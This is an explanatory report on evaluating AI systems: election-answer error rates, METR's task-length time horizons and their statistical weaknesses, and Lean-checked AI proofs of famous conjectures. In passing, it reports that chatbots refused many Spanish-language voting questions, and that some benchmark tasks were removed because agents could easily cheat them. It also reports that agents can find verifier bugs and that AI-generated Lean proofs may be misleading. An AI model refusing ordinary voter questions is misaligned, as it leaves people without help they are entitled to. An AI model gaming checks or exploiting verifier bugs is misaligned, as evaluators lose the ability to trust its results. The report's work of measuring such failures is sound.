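In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics stated something wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. A single figure for "AI chatbots" describes none of the products well, because the rate of wrong or outdated answers varied widely. It was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT. If all seven products contributed equally to the sample, the other four averaged about 7%.

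The error rate counts false statements, so a product can keep it low by declining to answer. When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An accuracy score would count those responses the same as wrong answers. Refusals inconvenience voters, but they are less likely than a wrong date to send someone to the polls on the wrong day.

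Anthropic disputed the result for Claude, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). The company said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test ran through its developer interface. This interface, which programmers use to build Claude into their own software, can lack instructions and features that the public website adds. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the website. If so, inactive safeguards would explain little of the error rate. Asking the same questions both ways on the same days would settle the dispute.

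AI Democracy Projects (2024) had experts rate five models' answers to voters' questions, which it collected through developer interfaces. The experts judged half the answers inaccurate, including one from Meta's Llama 2 that Californians could vote by text message. Meta told Quartz that the study had "analyzed the wrong Meta product", since Llama 2 was for developers. The testers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that the interfaces don't always give the same answers as the websites, but pointed out that public chatbots such as Poe ran on Llama 2. The result was relevant to people who used those chatbots, but it was weaker evidence about Meta's own assistant.

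Claude was also changing during the month of the test. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026), published on 15 October, reported that Anthropic would connect Claude to a voting database run by the nonprofit Democracy Works. The October figure may therefore mix answers from before and after the change, and is poor evidence of Claude's performance on Election Day.

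### What a benchmark score predicts for one domain

Other tests of election questions in the same year gave very different error rates. States United found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's in autumn 2025, but none in the 402 responses the two gave in early 2026. At least 79 of those 402 were only lists of links, with no statements that could be false. ChatGPT also left declared candidates out of 89% of its answers about who was running for governor. Arizona, for example, had at least nine candidates, and more were still filing. Answers with missing candidates were graded as incomplete, not inaccurate, so they did not raise the error rate above 0%.

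At the other extreme, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' election answers contained at least one factual error. Part of such a gap can come from whether testers count individual claims or whole answers. If an answer makes ten separate claims and each has a 96% chance of being right, about a third of answers will contain an error. The tests also covered different products and questions. Answers may also depend on who asks. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers studying this consider it too early for firm conclusions about accuracy.

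When tests of a single subject disagree this much, we can't learn much from a general benchmark about how a system performs on that subject. A high score on SimpleQA Verified is good evidence that a model has stored many stable facts, and it may help predict how accurately the model answers questions about past elections. Accuracy on voting logistics depends much more on whether the product searches, which pages it finds and what it does when they disagree.

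Even a benchmark that perfectly matched everyday use could miss a high error rate on a topic that is usually rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) put elections and voting at about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai during a single week before mid-October. If a third of the answers in those conversations were wrong, they would add less than 0.2 percentage points to Claude's overall error rate. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the share above 5% on Election Day, when the same error rate on election questions would have added about 1.7 points or more.

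## Measuring agents by the length of tasks they complete

A score of 60% on an agent benchmark means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were. METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

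### From timed experts to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, all scored by software. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer 30 seconds or less, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

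METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience and timed them on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times. Excluding the very short tasks, the professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts.

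To test an agent, METR chooses a harness using a separate set of practice tasks, then runs the agent several times on each real task. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs, and METR's current procedure uses six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Where the software gives partial scores, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. For the eight-hour research problems, the pass mark is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

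METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's results:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as going from four hours to eight. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, and gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

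Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate q:

horizon at q = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the term in the first bracket is 1/4.

### GPT-5 as a worked example

In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's horizon at 137 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, figures that tdo (2025) compared with earlier models' in *tdko's Shortform*. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 68 to 281 minutes. The two horizons are enough to recover the slope:

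- 25/137 = 0.182, so (1/4)^(1/β) = 0.182.
- Taking logarithms, 1/β = ln 0.182 / ln 0.25 ≈ 1.23, so β ≈ 0.81.
- At 90% success, the horizon is 137 × (1/9)^1.23, or about 9 minutes.
- At 99%, it is 137 × (1/99)^1.23, or about half a minute.

On this curve, an agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks is nearly certain to succeed only at tasks that take a person seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because it has too few suitable tasks to measure one. Such a figure would also depend heavily on which curve the analyst assumes.

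*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different curve, on which the success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. With a half-life of 137 minutes, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about two minutes. This curve fits GPT-5 less well because it puts the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. METR has also tried a Cauchy curve, which allows for more failures on very easy tasks. Fitted to GPT-5's two published horizons, it gives a 99% horizon of less than a trillionth of a second, so on that curve GPT-5 effectively never reaches 99%.

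The choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate can also change which model ranks higher. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes (interval 110 to 1,268), against 173 (81 to 411) for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 80% the order reversed, with 27 minutes for Opus and 32 for the OpenAI model, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. Opus had a flatter success curve because it did relatively well on long tasks. The upper end of its 50% interval was about 21 hours, but METR said it would be surprised by a true value above 20 hours, given its other experience with the model.

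### The measurements from 2025 to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

The interval for the trend is much narrower than the intervals for single models, because errors in the tasks affect all the models in a similar way. If METR happened to pick two-hour tasks that are unusually easy for AI systems, every model's horizon would be too long, but the growth from one model to the next would change little.

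In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set to 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. The table shows how the horizons changed, with 95% intervals in brackets.

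| Model | 50% horizon in minutes, 170 tasks | 50% horizon in minutes, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon rose 55% without any change to the model. Older models' horizons fell and newer ones' rose, so the estimated trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that the two versions share 155 tasks, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

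Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours after a correction that METR made in March. If o3's 121 minutes had doubled every 207 days, the best models would have reached only five or six hours by then. But the figure for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain. METR's intervals for models of this period often run from half the estimate to twice it, and they tend to be wider for models with the longest horizons, because few tasks are hard enough to show where those models begin to fail. Ajeya Cotra of METR notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that METR's task set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

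In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours. Measuring a 16-hour horizon requires the model to fail at enough tasks around and above that length, and METR had too few of them.

On 20 November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used new tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have horizons of about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are rounded and come without intervals. The update also included tasks that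 depend on judgement, and the models did worse on these.

Cotra had written that agents probably wouldn't still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks in December 2026, and the November figure is consistent with that. If the 3.6-month doubling continued, a horizon of 40 working hours would grow to 167 hours, about a month of work, in a little over seven months. From their long-run trend, Kwa and colleagues had projected a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

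METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every seven months, not every four months as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says. Four months is close to the later estimate for models released since 2023.

### How much the results depend on the analysis

The March 2026 correction concerned regularization, a penalty added to a fit to prevent extreme values. METR's penalty was the square of the slope, so it made all the curves slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The January figures in the table above predate the correction.

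In an analysis for METR, also from March 2026, Alexander Barry looked for other weaknesses. One experiment used Opus 4.6's real results but counted every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although the changed results were better than the real ones, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the whole curve flatter, which moves the 50% point up and the 80% point down.

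Barry then tried about ten other ways of drawing the curve. For Opus 4.6, the choice changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The method that best predicted results on unseen tasks gave every model the same slope, so estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

The choice of tasks made at least as much difference. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. Almost all of Opus 4.6's drop came from the public research problems, at which it did very well, so a handful of tasks on which one model is strong can move its result by hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the research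 problems.

The human times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too long by chance, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Barry estimated this effect by adding more noise, measuring how the horizon changed and extrapolating back to zero noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but the estimate is rough, and Barry could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

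ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found an error in the opposite direction. METR uses only the times of people who succeeded. If four people try a task and only the fastest finishes, the recorded length is too short for a typical expert. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If all the human times were too long, or all too short, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

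Growth is the more robust result because it depends on the ratio between models' horizons. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the ratio stays the same. The trend would change only if the error were different for long and short tasks. ErnestScribbler gives a possible example, which METR's public data can't confirm or rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

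The same ratio between two horizons can still mean different things at different points on the scale. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, allowing for a curve and estimating each task's difficulty from the systems' results. For these systems, difficulty barely rose between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, and it was close to a straight line elsewhere.

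Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons rose through the flat region in the years after GPT-4, so the chart probably exaggerates progress in that period. The new curves predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all twelve measures, mostly because their predictions were better for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems.

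Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They also calculated an ability score for each system without using human completion times, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. The chart may therefore track general ability on these tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could again rise unusually slowly or quickly with task length for tasks longer than a day, the range that METR's November update entered.

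### Clean tasks, newcomers and software

METR's tasks are easier to define than most work. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can check. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but they had improved at a similar rate on both. This supports the estimated rate of improvement more than the estimated length of tasks that models can complete. METR also reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

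A second objection is that the hired experts were new to each task, whereas an employee usually knows the project. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on a small set of real repairs to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. By that ratio, a task rated at two hours might take an experienced maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. METR accepts the objection and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

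The tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's follow-up work in other fields found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. In some fields, the time a task takes a human is a poor measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian mention that, for questions about videos, METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success. So a claim such as "AI can do tasks of up to a week" is wrong unless it names the kind of task and the success rate.

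Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what agents do at work. The article compares them with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These METR-style horizons were converted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rather than measured by METR. Some of the gap may come from that conversion, and some from work at the companies being messier than METR's tasks. If the companies measured tasks by their own employees' times, the difference between newcomers and maintainers could also explain a good part of the gap. Naam's comparison is still a strong reason not to read a horizon as the length of job that a company can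 hand over to an agent.

### A flatter curve for office work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to a much wider range of work. The MIT researchers took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in their jobs, keeping only those that had a substantial text component and for which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They wrote about 12,000 examples of these tasks and gave each one to five models from a set of 41. Workers with experience of the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9, producing over 60,000 ratings. A 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits, but only as minimally sufficient.

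Across all the models, 60% of answers reached that level, and 27% were better than an average worker's. Success fell only slowly as tasks got longer. The MIT researchers calculated that making a task ten times as long lowers the logarithm of the odds of success by 1.08 in METR's data and by 0.27 in their own. From 60%, that would reduce success to about 34% on METR's slope and about 53% on the MIT slope.

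The wave and the tide in the title describe what each slope would mean for workers. A steep curve is the wave, where each new model moves a narrow band of tasks from near-certain failure to near-certain success. A flat curve is the tide, where success rises a little on tasks of every length at once. The MIT data fit the tide, since models from 2025 improved on earlier ones by similar amounts on short and long tasks. The best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

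The length of task that AI systems complete at a fixed success rate, called the horizon, can double quickly even when success rates rise gradually. The MIT researchers calculate that it doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's data. In the MIT data, success falls only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in success lengthens the horizon a lot. At a success rate of 50%, doubling the horizon takes a gain of about 2 percentage points in the MIT data and about 8 in METR's. The researchers therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. At 80% success, the best models' horizon in their data never exceeded about five minutes.

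The reason the slopes differ is not settled. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changes its slope. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length would flatten the MIT curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. The researchers think the most likely cause is that METR's tasks have definite right answers, while office tasks often have many acceptable ones. Subject matter alone can't explain the difference, because computing and mathematical jobs in the MIT data also had a flat slope (−0.29).

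The test format may also matter. Each MIT task came with all the information needed, and the model replied once, in no more than 700 words. It didn't have to open files, recover from a failed command or follow a plan for hours. A report that takes a person two days may need only one good page from a model if somebody has already gathered the facts. METR's long tasks require an agent to act many times in a row, with more chances to go wrong as the work gets longer, so one would expect a steeper curve. The MIT figures are better evidence about drafting and answering than about agents that do a whole job.

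## Testing whether a system can prove theorems

The MIT researchers needed tens of thousands of human ratings because software can't check whether a memo is good enough to send. It can check whether a mathematical proof is valid, if someone writes the proof in a formal language. Most of the strongest recent evidence about AI and mathematics comes from proofs in Lean, one such language.

### How Lean checks a proof

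To prove a theorem in Lean, one first writes the statement, using definitions from the file or from a library. The library is usually Mathlib, which mathematicians have built and reviewed together. One then writes the proof, mostly as short commands that tell Lean to fill in routine steps. Lean turns these commands into a proof object, a full record of every inference. A small program called the kernel checks the proof object and rejects it if any step breaks the rules of Lean's logic. As long as the kernel works, mistakes in the commands cannot get an invalid proof accepted, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

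The following definition and theorem are adapted from an example on the website of Lean:

```
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop :=
  1 < p ∧ ∀ d, 1 < d → d < p → ¬ d ∣ p

theorem has_prime_factor (n : Nat) (h : 1 < n) :
    ∃ p, IsPrime p ∧ p ∣ n
```

A prime is a number greater than 1 with no divisor strictly between 1 and itself. The theorem says that every number n greater than 1 has a prime factor. If n is prime, it is its own prime factor. Otherwise, n has a smaller divisor d greater than 1. By the same argument, d has a prime factor, which also divides n.

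Now suppose the author leaves four symbols out of the definition:

```
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ d, 1 < d → d < p → ¬ d ∣ p
```

The theorem looks the same, but 1 now counts as prime, because there are no numbers between 1 and 1 to divide it. Since 1 divides everything, the whole proof is "take p = 1". Lean's kernel correctly accepts this proof because the formal statement is true, but the statement is no longer about prime factors.

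An error can also make a statement false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and cannot be proved. Someone will probably investigate the failed proof, so this kind of error is less dangerous for anyone judging an AI system than the faulty definition of a prime, which leads to a pass.

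### What a pass guarantees

Passing Lean's check guarantees that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms used. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes this from whether the statement is the intended one, which Lean cannot determine. It recommends stricter checks for proofs that may be deliberately misleading, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

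The first of these checks is to print the axioms a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so a fourth may mean that the author assumed something difficult instead of proving it. Lean also lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and that gap appears in the list as an extra axiom. A second check runs the stored proof through the kernel again, in case some code bypassed the kernel the first time. For the strictest check, someone writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement.

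In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny shows what each check catches, using seven tiny files that all compiled. Five of them seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Listing the axioms exposed two of the tricks, and rerunning the kernel exposed a third. Three other files passed every automatic test because their definitions were misleading, which only someone who reads the definitions will catch. One gave the plus sign a new meaning, and another left out the same condition as the faulty definition of a prime above.

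The kernel can have bugs, and AI agents have become good at finding them. After two rounds of fixes in August 2026, Lean's developers added four more kernels to the standard download (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, comes with a computer-checked proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, as long as standard set theory is consistent. Its creator, Breitner (2026), reports in *Riemann con leche* that no AI agent is known to have tried to exploit a Lean bug without being told to. A false proof would now have to get past several independently written programs, so a mistake in the statement is the more realistic worry.

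### Three separate abilities

"AI can prove theorems" can mean proving a formal statement that someone else has written, translating ordinary mathematics into Lean, or finding a proof that nobody knew. A system can be good at one of these and poor at another.

The first ability has the simplest benchmarks, because the kernel does all the grading. miniF2F contains 488 problems from school competitions and similar sources, already written in formal language. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved 63.5% of the test problems in August 2024. The next version reached 88.9% in April 2025, with up to 8,192 attempts at each problem. By that summer, ByteDance's Seed-Prover had solved nearly all of them.

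PutnamBench, which uses problems from a hard competition for North American undergraduates, stayed difficult only a little longer. DeepSeek's April 2025 model proved 49 of 658 problems. In September, a system called Hilbert proved 462 of 660, and in December Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 88%. Seed-Prover 1.5 proved only a third of FATE-X, a newer set of algebra problems at doctoral level. These scores are now out of date. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who are experts in Lean, write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems", both formally and informally.

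Translation is harder to score than proof because a translation can compile and still mean the wrong thing, and two correct translations may look quite different. A person has to compare the meanings, or software has to prove that the new statement is equivalent to a reference version. ProofNet pairs 371 undergraduate exercises in English with formal versions, so testers can use it for both translation and proof. On the proof task, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved 25.3% of the statements in 2024.

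*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) tested whether AI systems could take problems in English, translate them faithfully into formal statements and prove them. The best combination of translation and proof systems succeeded on about 36%, although their published scores on the separate tasks were 97% and 69%. Much of the drop occurred because the benchmark's English and formal versions disagreed for more than half of the problems. After the researchers corrected these, the best result was 70%. High scores on the original formal statements were therefore partly due to easier or different problems.

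Translation has since grown from single exercises to whole theories. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic used an internal model to produce a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the papers behind it. Asher found that the code proves the right theorem and follows the broad classical strategy, but that some intermediate results are narrower than the published ones or use different definitions. Any mathematician who subscribes to a frontier model can now check their own papers in Lean by following the instructions in *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026).

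A Lean file can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who took all 290 for computer-checked solutions would have been wrong about roughly 13% of them.

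FrontierMath, a well-known set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, checks answers rather than proofs. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, and a program compares the model's answer with the correct one. This lets Epoch test areas of mathematics for which nobody has written the Lean definitions. But a model can notice a pattern in small cases, assume that it continues and get full marks without a proof. Epoch makes this rarer by trying to choose problems whose answers are hard to guess. A high score shows that a system can find correct answers to hard questions, but not how many of those answers it could prove.

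### Who checked the proofs of autumn 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a function closely tied to the prime numbers can equal zero. The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines in total, and had no conventional paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

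No person could read that in a day, but people didn't have to. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result on 21 November, after answering four questions that Buzzard had published the week before:

- Is the formal statement right? It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it well before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the task easier.
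- Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did.
- Does it prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
- Is the proof valid? Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a log of the individual checks, that the proof used only the three standard axioms and that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. A kernel written in Rust took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Older versions of two checkers gave no verdict because they did not support one construction in the proof, but a newer version of one of them accepted it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate set of checks, which also passed. Both used Claude Code,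 Anthropic's coding agent, to run their checks. The verdict came from the kernels rather than from Claude's judgement, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. The evidence that Claude and Alpöge proved the theorem is therefore about as strong as evidence in mathematics gets, although few people, if any, could yet explain the whole argument. Rubinstein's guide to the original proof had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

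The second case needed much more human judgement. OpenAI submitted a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Mathlib had no vetted statement to compare it with, so a panel of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, checked whether the definitions and the theorem matched the standard ones.

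Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. No kernel could have detected this problem. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, which affects how much of the achievement belongs to the AI but not whether the theorem is true.

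The third case is VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since 1979. It concerns two formulas for combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent, which differ only in their plus and minus signs. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant, but the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent, except in some unusual number systems where the signs make no difference.

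Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP less than four hours apart, on 23 November in the United States. Anthropic's came with about 73,000 lines of Lean and OpenAI's with about 440,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Lean had checked every step, but *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that, according to Anthropic's project page, no human mathematician had checked the proof. A reader who trusts the kernel only had to confirm that the Lean definitions of VP, VNP and an arithmetic circuit were the usual ones, which is far less work than checking a 70-page argument. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). Two separate formalizations are less likely to contain the same mistake in a definition, although people still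 need to read both.

Some statements are so long that reading them is a research project. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a large area of algebra. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that a proof exists. This is reasonable for a classification, because a wrongly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. It would be a bad argument for the theorem about prime factors, where the wrong definition made the proof easier.

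### What one proof leaves open

An accepted proof shows that a system can prove a theorem in the simplest of the four meanings of "can", which is that it has done so once. It doesn't show how often the system would succeed on other problems of similar difficulty. Estimating that requires knowing how many problems the lab tried, which labs rarely publish. OpenAI's October release contained 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to Quanta Magazine's account, which Torres summarizes. The success rate would be about 94% if OpenAI had tried 400 problems, but below 1% if it had tried 40,000.

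Choosing which successes to publicize can also make a system look more general than it is. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. He says one could previously have asked whether AI was only solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. This is a good answer to the suspicion that somebody chose the target after the fact, but one result doesn't give a success rate, since the system may have failed on many other problems.

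The amount of human help also varied. Alpöge and Claude had worked together for months. In the letter announcing the proof, Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guiding the work to the right analogous situation, after which Claude "far outpaced" its human partner. The letter supports the claim that an expert number theorist working with Claude could prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. It is weaker evidence that Claude could have done so from a one-line request. OpenAI's single-prompt results are better evidence of what a model can do by itself, but most are on less famous problems.

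A few papers state the division of labour clearly. One from August 2026 on the zeros of the same function lists Claude (2026) as its only author. According to a note on the first page, Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, Ralph Furman and Alpöge independently re-derived the argument, and Eric Easley organized the Lean version. The note makes clear which system the claim is about, and would be even more useful if it included the number of approaches that failed.

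Large amounts of computing can hide a low success rate per attempt. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). If they all ran the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century for one agent. Suppose, as an illustration, that 10,000 agents worked separately and each had one chance in 10,000 of finding a proof. The team would have a 63% chance of finding at least one.

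Measuring reliability requires fixing the list of problems before the systems see them and then counting the failures. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians did this with First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not yet published. Most of the experts consulted judged that Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia had solved six of the ten, though the experts disagreed about one of the six. The questions required written proofs, so the verdict depended on people reading the proofs. With only ten questions, the Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 31% to 83%, and the system is now many months old.

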